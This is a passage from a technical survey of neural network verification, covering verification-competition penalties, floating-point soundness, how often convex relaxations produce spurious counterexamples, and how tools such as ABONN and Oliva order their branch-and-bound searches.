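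| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, accounts for 84% of them. According to its entry, the invalid witnesses came from a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples after the search, which Shriver has since fixed. The numbers largely fit this explanation. Agate received no credit for a violation on any benchmark, and on safeNLP, for example, its 661 penalties nearly match the 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found. Agate was probably finding real violations and then writing them out incorrectly.

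The bug may not explain every case. Agate received at least 14 of its penalties on properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so no valid witness should exist for them. One is on a database and video-streaming benchmark where α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances, and the others are on the image-generation and power-grid benchmarks. Agate's entry also mentions that its parser could not handle strict inequalities, but does not connect this to any penalty.

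The report doesn't explain the penalties for NeuralSAT or nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University. In the safeNLP results for instances 239 to 427, both were penalized only where the property is false. Either an invalid witness or a false proof would produce this pattern. In total, NeuralSAT received credit for proving 390 of the 418 true properties, so at least 58 of its 86 penalties must be on false ones.

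Rounding in the outputs is an unlikely cause. These classifiers have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so rounding error should stay well below 10⁻⁴ unless the scores are very large. The cause could also be a badly formatted file, an error in the verifier, or an input slightly outside its limits, since the 2026 check gives inputs no tolerance.

The previous year's results are suggestive but do not settle the question. In 2025, NeuralSAT received no penalties on safeNLP and credit for 645 violations. Both reports list the same version of its code. If that is correct, the new check or the new selection of instances made the difference. But the listing could be out of date, since CORA's entries for 2024 and 2025 also share a version number even though they link to different repositories.

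These penalties affected the ranking, whatever their cause. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones on safeNLP, which left it with −3,270 points and a benchmark score of 0. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and passed PyRAT for third place overall by about one point.

SuperSimple's 14 penalties come from SAT ReLU, a benchmark where rounding is much more likely to matter. The benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks whose counterexamples must have every input equal to exactly 0 or 1. Any other value makes the second output positive, and the specification requires it to be zero or less. If an attack stops at 0.999999, its counterexample therefore fails the exact check, although it may pass with the tolerance. SuperSimple uses an attack to find its counterexamples, so inexact inputs are a plausible cause of the penalties,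 but the report does not confirm this.

None of these totals measures how often relaxation produces spurious counterexamples. A complete verifier tests each candidate before reporting it, so a spurious one should reach the organisers only if the verifier's own test was missing or wrong.

### Rounding errors in proofs

The verifier also rounds when computing the relaxed bound. If the exact bound is −10⁻⁸ but the computed one is +10⁻⁸, the verifier reports that the property is proved even though the exact bound does not prove it. This error is harder to catch than an invalid witness, because no single run of the network can confirm a proof.

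The usual protection is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. PyRAT's developers are the only team in the 2026 competition to advertise floating-point soundness, and they limit the claim to CPUs. Their 2025 entry had no such limit. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

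Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that even this protection does not extend to the deployed network. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the verifier's bounds contain the network's exact output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain the output that the deployed network computes in floating point. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

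For the neuron from the start of this section, a verifier that adds the two large terms first gets 1, which is the exact network's output. This sum has no rounding error, so the verifier's interval contains only 1. If the deployed program adds the terms from left to right, it gets 0, which lies outside that interval.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior changes with details of the environment they run in, such as the order and precision of the operations. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. Because they were designed to exploit such differences, the experiment does not show how often an ordinary trained network would behave this way. The result matters most when the person who supplies the network has a reason to cheat. The researchers also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation, since the verifier has to account for every way the deployed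 program might round.

Errors in a general-purpose solver can also lead to false proofs. After the 2024 competition, the α,β-CROWN team found that the verifier Marabou had given unsound answers on a benchmark of vision transformers. Marabou had passed its constraints to the commercial solver Gurobi, which can report that no solution exists on instances where counterexamples are expected. A verifier treats that result as proof that the property holds. The Marabou team was still investigating when Brix and colleagues published their report, so the cause could have been rounding or an ordinary bug.

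### What a fixed reference run leaves open

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run is itself a floating-point calculation. Using the same software each time makes the verdict repeatable, but it can still be mathematically wrong. If the exact margin at an input is +10⁻⁸ and the reference program computes −10⁻⁸, the witness counts as CORRECT, and a tool that has correctly proved the property loses 150 points. If the exact margin is −10⁻⁸ and the program computes +10⁻⁸, the input is a real counterexample but passes only with the tolerance, and a tool that has falsely proved the property can keep its points.

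Computing with exact fractions could settle this kind of dispute for a ReLU network, because every stored weight and input is a fraction and the network only adds, multiplies and compares them. This would be slower, and it would not work directly for functions such as the sigmoid. It would also show only whether the exact network violates the property, and a deployed copy could still behave differently.

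The reference environment also differs slightly between tools, because the organisers run the check on the processor of whichever machine type each team chose. In 2026, nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple chose one type and the other ten tools chose another. In principle, the same borderline input could receive different labels depending on which team submitted it. Kaulen and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples that hold across hardware. A verifier could do this by continuing its search after the margin turns negative, until the violation is much larger than any likely rounding error. This works only if the region contains such a violation, and sometimes the lowest margin is barely below zero.

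The check also cannot test an "unsat" answer when nobody finds a counterexample. On the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no tool found a violation. The benchmark's designers had removed instances where an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received full marks, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5. ACT's proofs for the 77 instances that α,β-CROWN did not prove may be correct, but the competition had no way to check them.

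In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to submit a proof with every "unsat" answer. A separate program could then check ACT's 77 extra results without waiting for a counterexample. Such a proof would still apply only to the network evaluated in exact arithmetic, unless it also modelled the rounding on a particular machine.

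## How often do spurious counterexamples arise?

No study appears to have directly measured how often spurious counterexamples arise. Verification papers usually report how many properties a tool settles, how long it takes and sometimes how many sub-problems it visits, but not how many of its candidate counterexamples prove spurious when checked on the real network. The published figures still allow rough estimates of how often the first relaxed bound fails to prove a true property and how many spurious candidates a verifier encounters in a full search.

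### How often the first bound fails

SuperSimple, the 2026 competition baseline, runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It is useful here because it stops at the first bound, and any negative bound it computes for a true property is a false alarm. Ladner and colleagues published results for eight benchmarks on which SuperSimple proved at least some properties and the best tools settled every instance, so the number of true properties is clear. The table shows six of them. It leaves out NN4Sys, the benchmark on databases and video streaming (26 of 194 proved), because its networks have up to 37 million parameters and may have caused timeouts. It also leaves out SAT ReLU (31 of 50 proved), because an invalid counterexample may have ended some runs before SuperSimple computed a bound.

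| Benchmark | Subject | True properties | Proved by SuperSimple | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | Malware classification | 121 | 120 | 1% |
| Dist Shift | Distorted handwritten digits | 64 | 53 | 17% |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 139 | 54 | 61% |
| safeNLP | Text classification | 418 | 161 | 61% |
| ReluSplitter | Older problems rewritten to be harder | 96 | 28 | 71% |
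| LinearizeNN | Approximation of a neural controller | 59 | 14 | 76% |

Across the six benchmarks in the table, SuperSimple failed to prove 467 of 897 true properties, or 52%. That average is weak evidence about verification in general, since nearly half of the properties come from safeNLP and the rates on individual benchmarks range from 1% to 76%.

The safeNLP figure is probably the most reliable. Its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so computing the bounds should take far less than the 20 seconds allowed. With one hidden layer, the verifier can compute the exact range of every neuron's input, so α-CROWN can match LP. The Python toolbox n2v, which can over-approximate a network with a different method based on the same triangles, also proved exactly 161 properties. If n2v used that method here, 161 is probably close to the most that triangle relaxations can prove on this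 benchmark.

These figures also help interpret an "unknown" result. On safeNLP, SuperSimple's attack found all 662 violations, so each of the 257 instances SuperSimple left open was a false alarm. On ACAS Xu, it left 94 instances open, and the property held in 85 of them.

### What the shortfall leaves out

A tool can fail to prove a property for reasons unrelated to relaxation. It may run out of time or memory, or the network may contain an operation it doesn't support. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, which makes timeouts more likely on large networks.

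CIFAR-100 is a likely example. SuperSimple proved none of the 127 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, but its attack found all 33 known violations, so it could load and run the networks. The networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and the time limit was about 100 seconds per instance, so the bounding step may never have finished. The same may be true of TinyImageNet, where SuperSimple proved 0 of 139 properties. Counting these unproved properties as false alarms would put the false-alarm rate at 100% on both benchmarks, with no evidence that the relaxation caused the failures.

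On cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, SuperSimple found all six violations but proved none of the six true properties. This zero is easier to believe because the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, so time and memory were probably not the problem. Each property also covers the system's entire state space, which is a very large region to bound in one step.

The shortfall is also a count of properties, not individual bounds. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins to check for each image, and a single negative bound leaves the property unproved, so the share of bounds that fail can be much lower than the share of properties left unproved. However, SuperSimple tries α-CROWN whenever CROWN fails, so a verifier that used CROWN alone would raise at least as many false alarms.

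### Counting spurious candidates in a search

When branch and bound proves a property, the size of the tree determines the number of spurious candidates. Each split adds two nodes, so a finished tree of N nodes contains (N − 1)/2 sub-problems that the verifier split and (N + 1)/2 that it closed. The verifier splits a sub-problem only when the bound is negative and the candidate fails the test. Since the property is true, all of these candidates are spurious, so a proof with 501 nodes involved 250 of them.

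The number of spurious candidates shows how hard a problem was, but the percentage is almost meaningless. Spurious candidates turn up at 49% of the nodes in a finished proof with 51 nodes and at almost exactly 50% in one with 50,001. In both proofs, every candidate tested was spurious.

The formula assumes that the verifier splits one neuron at a time and tests a candidate before every split. If the run times out or finds a real violation, (N − 1)/2 is a minimum, because some sub-problems may have produced spurious candidates but not been split yet. In the seven-node example from Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the formula gives three spurious candidates, but the verifier found four before a real one ended the search.

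The same researchers recorded the size of a baseline verifier's search tree on each of 690 problems, using two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. More than half of the trees had between 50 and 1,000 nodes, which means at least 25 to 500 spurious candidates each. The baseline settled only 276 problems within its 1,000-second limit, so most of the counts come from unfinished searches.

Zhang and colleagues also made these problems harder than average. For each image, they adjusted the radius, up to 16/255, until the baseline built a tree with more than one node, so every problem in the set began with a failed bound and a spurious candidate. We can use the set to measure how long a search can become after that, but not how often a search is needed.

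Li and colleagues report branch counts for four networks but don't describe any such filter. The figures below are for BaBSR, a standard rule that splits the neuron expected to improve the bound most.

| Network | Median branches | Mean branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0 | 911 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1 | 1,699 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 5 | 33,533 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 52 | 63,474 | 5% |

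The medians are far smaller than the means. On CIFAR-10 Base, the easier half of the problems accounts for at most about 0.04% of all branches. A typical problem on these networks produces between zero and a few dozen spurious candidates, while a few very hard ones produce nearly all of them. The exact conversion from branches to spurious candidates depends on whether a "branch" means a split or a sub-problem, which Li and colleagues don't specify. Each split follows one spurious candidate, but only about half of the sub-problems in a finished proof produce one.

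Tree sizes also depend on the verifier's speed. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 networks with the same three names, which are probably the same networks, but their baseline solved LPs on a CPU. Li and colleagues ran their searches inside α,β-CROWN on a GPU, which can process far more sub-problems before the time limit. A faster tool can therefore record more spurious candidates on a hard problem just because it examines more sub-problems.

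### The convex relaxation barrier

Some of SuperSimple's failures might disappear with more gradient steps or a better solver. Salman and colleagues computed the best possible triangle bounds in 2019, which show the most that such changes could help. On MNIST, they compared these bounds with the results of an exact integer-programming solver given an hour per problem.

Their figures give the share of robust images that the best triangle relaxation failed to prove robust. For a normally trained network at a radius of 0.02, the exact solver proved 86.5% of the test images robust and showed that 10.2% were not, so between 86.5% and 89.8% were robust. The relaxation proved 73.6% robust, so it missed 15% to 18% of the robust images. The table gives the same calculation for other radii and training methods, all for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

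| Training method | Radius | Robust images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 15–18% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 33–57% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 66–96% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 5–6% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 13–18% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 41–54% |
| Relaxation-based | 0.1 | 3% |
| Relaxation-based | 0.2 | 2% |
| Relaxation-based | 0.3 | 1% |
| Relaxation-based | 0.4 | 3% |

The ranges are wide where the exact solver often ran out of time. Every missed image is a false alarm that a better solver for the triangle relaxation could not have avoided.

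Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that it applies to methods that use the dual problem, in which the verifier attaches a weight to each constraint and adjusts the weights to raise the bound. Many verifiers had used the dual because it is faster. For ReLU networks, even the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same optimum as the best layer-by-layer relaxation. α-CROWN is subject to the same limit because each of its bounds is valid for the triangle relaxation and so can't exceed the best bound from that relaxation.

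They trace the looseness to the separate treatment of neurons in the same layer, the build-up of errors from layer to layer, and the error each unstable neuron adds.

### What raises the rate

The clearest effect in these figures is that of the radius. The three rows for normal training use a single network, and the share of robust images missed rises from at most 18% at a radius of 0.02 to at least 66% at 0.05. The largest error the upper line allows, at z = 0, is

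u|l|/(u + |l|).

For a neuron whose input ranges from −r to r, this error is r/2. If the neuron is in the first layer, doubling the radius doubles r and therefore the error. A larger radius also makes more neurons unstable. For example, a first-layer neuron whose input ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 is stable, so the verifier represents it exactly. At twice the radius, its input ranges from −0.6 to 2.6, and the verifier has to relax it. As the ball grows, the true minimum margin also shrinks or stays the same, so a smaller error may be enough to produce a spurious counterexample.

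The number of unstable neurons matters even if the network computes exactly the same function. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3. It is stable, so its output is simply z. Replacing it with

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

changes nothing in the real network, because this expression also equals z. But both of the new neurons are unstable. At z = 2, the relaxation lets the first one output 0.5 while the second outputs 0, so the total can reach 2.5 instead of 2. The ReluSplitter benchmark applies this general idea, turning stable neurons into unstable ones to make existing problems harder. SuperSimple missed 71% of its true properties. The benchmark also contains the original problems and the report doesn't list them separately, so that figure does not measure the effect of the rewriting alone.

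Depth should also raise the rate, since errors accumulate from layer to layer, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Salman and colleagues' results at a radius of 0.1, linear relaxation failed to verify 42% to 53% of the robust images for an adversarially trained network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and 41% to 54% for one with two layers of 100 neurons. These networks differ in both width and depth, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. The safeNLP results show that false alarms can be common even with a single hidden layer.

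Network size alone is a poor predictor of how often spurious counterexamples arise. SuperSimple proved 120 of 121 true properties on MalBeWare, whose networks have 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters, but only 161 of 418 on safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000. One possible reason is the size of the regions, since each safeNLP box has to contain the numerical representations of many altered versions of a sentence.

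Training can make a larger difference than any of these. At a radius of 0.1, the best triangle relaxation failed to verify at least 41% of the robust images for the adversarially trained network, but only 3% for one trained with a relaxation. Adversarial training makes the network resist the violations that an attack finds, whereas relaxation-based training improves the relaxed bound and so favours weights for which that bound is tight. At this radius, relaxation-based training reduced accuracy only slightly, with a test error on unaltered images of 4.1%, compared with 3.3% for adversarial training. At a radius of 0.4, however, the relaxation-trained network misclassified 68% of unaltered images. Few images are robust in that case, so a low false alarm rate is of limited use.

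More recent networks show a similar trade-off. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per property. For the two CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at a radius of 8/255, about 1.3% of the runs timed out. At 2/255, the rates were 6.6% and 14.3%. The networks for the larger radius were easier to verify but much less accurate, classifying about 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84% to 85% for the smaller radius. Timeouts understate how often the first bound fails because they leave out the searches that finished.

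### Tighter relaxations

The barrier applies to relaxations that look only at the interval of each neuron's input. A verifier can do better by using the values that went into the weighted sum. In example A, the triangle's upper line for y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is y₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. But two stronger bounds also hold everywhere on the square:

y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and y₁ ≤ 1 − x₂.

The triangle's line is just the average of these two. At the spurious candidate (−1, −1), it allows y₁ to be 1, while the first of the stronger bounds forces it to be 0. Substituting that bound into the margin gives

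m ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) − (x₁ + 1) = x₂ + 1.5,

which is never below 0.5. The verifier proves the property without splitting. In example B, the same substitution gives 1 − 0.4x₁ + x₂, whose minimum is −0.4 at (1, −1). This is the real counterexample that the triangle relaxation missed. The improvement is not always this complete, and a neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such bounds, so a practical verifier has to select a few.

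*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) compared FastC2V, a method of this type, with DeepPoly, with an LP solver that uses triangle relaxations, and with kPoly, which relaxes several neurons together. The table gives the number of images each method verified on three MNIST networks, the first two fully connected and the third convolutional.

| Method | 6x100 | 9x200 | ConvBig |
|---|---|---|---|
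| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 652 |
| LP with triangles | 201 | 307 | 743 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 392 | 691 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 |

On the 6x100 network, at least 441 images were robust, so DeepPoly missed at least 64% of the robust images, LP at least 54% and FastC2V at least 37%. Improving the relaxation helped more than solving the triangle relaxation exactly, and it could also be much faster. On 9x200, LP took an average of 2,825 seconds per image, while FastC2V took 57 seconds and verified 85 more images. On the convolutional network, however, LP verified the most images.

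The small network from the first section shows why relaxing neurons together helps. Its two neurons have the inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Either output can reach 2, but not both at once, because |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2 on the square. So y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 holds for every input in the square. The triangles allow the sum to reach 3, which is why the relaxed bound was −0.5. Adding the joint constraint raises the bound to the true minimum of 0.5.

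A constraint like this, called a cutting plane, removes part of the relaxation without excluding any behavior the network can produce. α,β-CROWN now includes two methods that use cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives them from the branch-and-bound search. α,β-CROWN is therefore no longer confined to the triangle relaxation, although its initial bounds still are.

Repeatedly tightening the neuron intervals without changing the type of relaxation has had more limited results. Yang and colleagues' tool, DeepSRGR, narrows the intervals inside a region where the bound has failed, then checks whether any of the region is left. In a test on 50 MNIST images with difficult radii, 13 regions remained after 50 rounds. Some of these may contain real violations rather than false alarms.

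The 2026 competition results do not show how much cutting planes reduce the false alarm rate. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties in the main track and SuperSimple proved 544, but splitting, integer programming and faster hardware also contributed to the difference. Measuring the effect of cutting planes alone would require running the same tool on the same true properties, with and without cutting planes, and recording the sign of the first bound each time.

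## Does ranking sub-problems by their relaxed bound mislead the search?

Branch and bound usually has many open sub-problems, and the verifier must choose which one to split next. The choice cannot change the verdict, but when the property is false it can determine whether the verifier finds a violation after ten sub-problems or ten thousand. The relaxed bound is an obvious guide because the verifier has already computed it for every open sub-problem. However, a sub-problem with a bound of −2 is not necessarily closer to a violation than one with a bound of −0.1.

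### Two reasons for a low bound

The definition of the relaxation gap can be rearranged to give

relaxed bound = true minimum margin − relaxation gap.

The verifier knows only the left-hand side. A very negative bound may come from a real violation or just from a loose relaxation. Suppose a split produces these two halves:

| | True minimum margin | Relaxation gap | Relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
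| Left half | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.3 |
| Right half | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |

A verifier that always takes the sub-problem with the lowest bound searches the left one first, where there is no violation. In general, the ranking puts two sub-problems in the wrong order when the one with the lower bound has the larger gap and the gaps differ by more than the bounds do. Here the gaps differ by 1.1 and the bounds by 0.6.

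Examples A and B have bounds of −0.5 and −0.6. If they were open sub-problems in the same search, the verifier would correctly start with B, which contains the violation. But if A's relaxation were only slightly looser, by just over 0.1, the verifier would start with A.

The verifier eventually recovers from a wrong choice because splitting shrinks the gap. Every part of the left half has a true minimum of at least 0.2, so its bound rises above −0.7 once its gap falls below 0.9, if not sooner. When every open part of the left half has a bound above −0.7, the verifier moves to the right half. The wrong choice adds the work of bounding sub-problems on the left until then, and there could be two of them or several thousand.

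A split can also make the bound worse. The true minimum cannot fall when the region gets smaller, so if a half has a lower bound than its parent, its relaxation gap must have grown. This can happen in α,β-CROWN, which searches for new slopes in each sub-problem and may end up with worse ones. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the tool's search trees on 500 problems. Depending on the network, the bound rose or stayed the same in 96.6% to 99.9% of steps from parent to child. A growing gap is therefore a rare source of false leads. A more common risk is that two regions have very different gaps from the start, as in the table.

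### Counterexample potentiality

Two recent tools rank sub-problems by a score called counterexample potentiality, which is meant to reflect how likely each one is to contain a violation. Fukuda and colleagues introduced it in ABONN, and Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping group, use the same formula in Oliva. A sub-problem's score is:

- −∞ if its bound is positive, since it cannot contain a violation;
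- +∞ if its bound is negative and its candidate is a real counterexample;
- λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · bound/lowest bound in all other cases.

Depth is the number of splits that led to the sub-problem, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The lowest bound is normally that of the original problem. Since both bounds are negative, their ratio lies between 0 and 1. The weight λ also lies between 0 and 1, and both tools set it to 0.5.

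The score includes depth because each split removes a relaxed neuron, so if the bound is still negative after many splits, the relaxation is less likely to be the cause. The verifier cannot directly measure the relaxation gap in the identity above, so the score uses depth as a substitute. The substitute is rough because one badly relaxed neuron can contribute more error than a hundred others.

The score does not use the real margin at a failed candidate, which the verifier has just computed. If the candidate lies inside the sub-problem, this margin is an upper limit on the true minimum. Subtracting the relaxed bound from it then gives an upper limit on the gap between the true minimum and the relaxed bound. If the difference is small, the relaxation is already tight on that sub-problem.

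In ABONN's worked example, described earlier, the two halves of the original problem have the same depth, so their scores differ only because of their bounds, −2.52 and −2.65. Dividing these by the lowest bound, −2.7, gives 0.93 and 0.98, and ABONN chooses the half with −2.65. Splitting that half reveals the real counterexample and ends the search after ABONN has bounded five sub-problems. A verifier that works through the tree level by level needs seven.

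In this case the ranking was right, but the two bounds differed by only 0.13. A slightly larger gap in the other half would have made ABONN explore that half first. The example also shows no benefit from including depth, because taking the lowest bound first gives the same choice.

### How much does depth count?

Depth has very little influence on the order in the networks on which the two groups tested their tools. Neither paper points this out, but it follows from the formula. The largest network, CIFAR-10 Deep, has 6,756 ReLUs, so depth/K is about 0.003 for a sub-problem at depth 20. With λ = 0.5, twenty extra splits change the order of two sub-problems only if their bounds differ by less than about 0.3% of the lowest bound, which is 0.008 if the lowest bound is −2.7.

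Depth matters somewhat more in the smallest network, which has 512 ReLUs. Twenty splits count for about 4% of the lowest bound there. Zhang and colleagues explain Oliva with a network of only four ReLUs, where a single split counts for 25%, so depth has far more influence in their example than in the experiments.

On large networks, ranking by counterexample potentiality is almost the same as taking the lowest bound first. So it does little to correct for a loose relaxation, and the tools need other ways to limit the effect of a misleading bound.

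### How ABONN hedges

ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends most of its effort on promising branches but keeps returning to neglected ones. In each round, it starts at the original problem and moves down the tree until it reaches a sub-problem it has not split. It splits this sub-problem, scores the two halves, and passes the higher score back up the tree, so each node holds the best score found below it.

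On the way down, ABONN chooses between two halves with a rule called UCB1. It adds a bonus to each half's score and takes the larger total:

score + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of sub-problems examined so far in the parent's part of the tree, n is the number in that half, and c is 0.2 by default. The bonus shrinks as ABONN spends more time in a half and grows slowly in the half it ignores.

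Suppose the parent of the two halves in the table above has the lowest bound, −1.5, and the network is large enough that depth can be ignored. The left half then scores 0.5 × 1.3/1.5 = 0.43 and the right half scores 0.23. The calculation below assumes that splitting the left half does not improve its score.

| Sub-problems examined on the left | Left total | Right total | ABONN's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
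| 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | Left |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.59 | Left |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.63 | Right |

ABONN splits two sub-problems in the left half, which is the wrong one, and then tries the right half, even though the score still favours the left. If those splits raised the bounds on the left, ABONN would switch at least as early. Without the bonus, the verifier would stay on the left until every bound there had risen above −0.7.

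The bonus has much more influence than depth. If ABONN has examined 81 sub-problems in one half and 19 in the other, the bonus for the less-examined half is larger by 0.07. Twenty levels of depth in the largest network add only 0.0015 to a score. The bonus also diverts ABONN when the ranking is right, so it slows the search on problems where the lowest bound leads directly to a violation.

### How Oliva hedges

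Oliva comes in two versions. The greedy version always follows the highest score, even if that score is misleading. The other uses simulated annealing, a method that makes many random choices early on and fewer as a parameter T, called the temperature, decreases. Oliva starts T at 1 and multiplies it by 0.99 in each round.

At each fork, Oliva computes

exp(−(higher score − lower score)/T)

and, with this probability, ignores the ranking and picks one of the two halves at random. Otherwise it takes the half with the higher score. For the two halves above, whose scores differ by 0.2, the chance of going right is about 41% in the first round. It falls to 29% after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 300. Once Oliva has proved a whole branch, the branch's score is −∞ and the chance of returning to it is zero.

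This kind of hedge has an advantage over UCB1 because running the tool again with a different random seed produces a different search. Zhang and colleagues compared the annealing version with ABONN on 34 problems that contain violations. On the harder ones, ABONN often found nothing, while repeated runs of Oliva succeeded. In one case, ABONN failed even after they let it run past the 1,000-second limit. The comparison favours Oliva, though, because several attempts use more total computing time than one. A fairer test would give ABONN the same total time as Oliva on every problem.

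### How many problems the tools settled

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Their baseline handles sub-problems in the order it creates them. It uses the same bounding method and the same rule for choosing neurons as ABONN, so comparing them isolates the effect of the order.

| Network | Problems | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
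| MNIST L2 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST L4 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| Total | 552 | 230 | 249 | 397 |

ABONN solved nearly four times as many problems as the baseline on CIFAR-10 Base, but slightly fewer on both MNIST networks. The speedups are harder to interpret because the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 24.7 on CIFAR-10, while its main text gives a range of around 20 to 80.

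The results for Oliva, on 690 problems, show a similar pattern:

| Network | Problems | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST L2 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST L4 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
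| Total | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

The greedy version settled 271 problems that the baseline did not, and missed 8 that the baseline settled. The annealing version, which hedges against a misleading ranking, settled 29 fewer problems overall than the greedy one in the single run that the table reports. But it settled 11 that the greedy version missed, so the ranking may have misled the greedy search in some of those cases.

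Oliva's median speedup over the baseline was about 2.2 and its mean about 7. Individual speedups ranged from 0.02, where Oliva took 50 times as long as the baseline, to 81. The median was close to 1 on both MNIST networks and about 7 on CIFAR-10 Base. These figures probably leave out problems that neither tool settled, which would have a ratio of about 1. On CIFAR-10 Deep, the greedy version left 51 problems unsettled, but its lowest reported speedup is 1.01. Including the unsettled problems would lower the overall median.

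One likely reason for the larger gains on CIFAR-10 is that each bound takes longer to compute on those networks. The baseline can then examine fewer sub-problems before the time limit, so it matters more which ones it examines.

### Why order matters less when the property is true

If the property is true, the verifier has to prove every sub-problem, so it cannot stop early, whatever the order. If a proof needs 501 sub-problems, the verifier computes 501 bounds whether it starts with the sub-problem that has the lowest bound or the highest. This assumes that the choice of neuron and the bound depend only on the sub-problem, not on what the verifier examined earlier.

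One real counterexample is enough to show that a property is false. Suppose the only sub-problem that reveals one is eight splits below the original problem, and no sub-problem can be verified before that depth. A verifier that takes the correct branch every time computes 17 bounds, one for the original problem and two after each split. A verifier that works level by level must process 255 problems before it reaches that depth, and computes between 256 and 511 bounds in total. The correct order is therefore 15 to 30 times faster, and the advantage roughly doubles with each additional level. A search with a poor ranking could still examine almost every other sub-problem first.

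The experiments mostly fit this account. Zhang and colleagues report that both versions of Oliva took about as long as the baseline on true properties. On false ones, the greedy version had a median speedup of about 2.5 on CIFAR-10 Base, and both versions were around three times faster on CIFAR-10 Deep. The comparison on false properties appears to cover only problems that the baseline also settled, which would explain why 2.5 is well below the overall median of about 7 on CIFAR-10 Base. The breakdown would then leave out many of the problems on which Oliva helped most.

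The one exception was CIFAR-10 Deep, where ABONN was also faster than the baseline on true properties. This surprised Fukuda and colleagues, who suggest that visiting sub-problems in a different order led to better choices of neuron. They leave the question to future work.

Ren and colleagues later compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems and listed proofs and violations separately. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Oliva. The table includes the stronger of the two versions of their own tool, BMiner.

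| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMiner | 373 | 12 | 385 |

In its own paper, Oliva settled far more problems than α,β-CROWN. In a later test, it found six times as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved 80 fewer properties, and it came last overall. The mix of true and false properties probably explains much of the difference. Most of the properties the tools settled in the later test were true, and exploring sub-problems in a good order saves no work on those. The shortfall in proofs is more likely due to differences in how Oliva and α,β-CROWN compute their bounds.

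Neither ABONN's nor Oliva's problem set had a controlled balance of true and false properties. Zhang and colleagues chose radii that exclude problems a single bound settles, but this doesn't ensure that the share of violations is typical.

### Was earlier practice really first come, first served?

Both ABONN and Oliva present their ranking as an improvement on a "first come, first served" search, in which the verifier always takes the sub-problem that has waited longest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the algorithm to Bunel and colleagues, but in experiments published five years before ABONN and Oliva, Bunel and colleagues always chose the sub-problem with the lowest bound. They also mention that such a rule can help a verifier find violations early.

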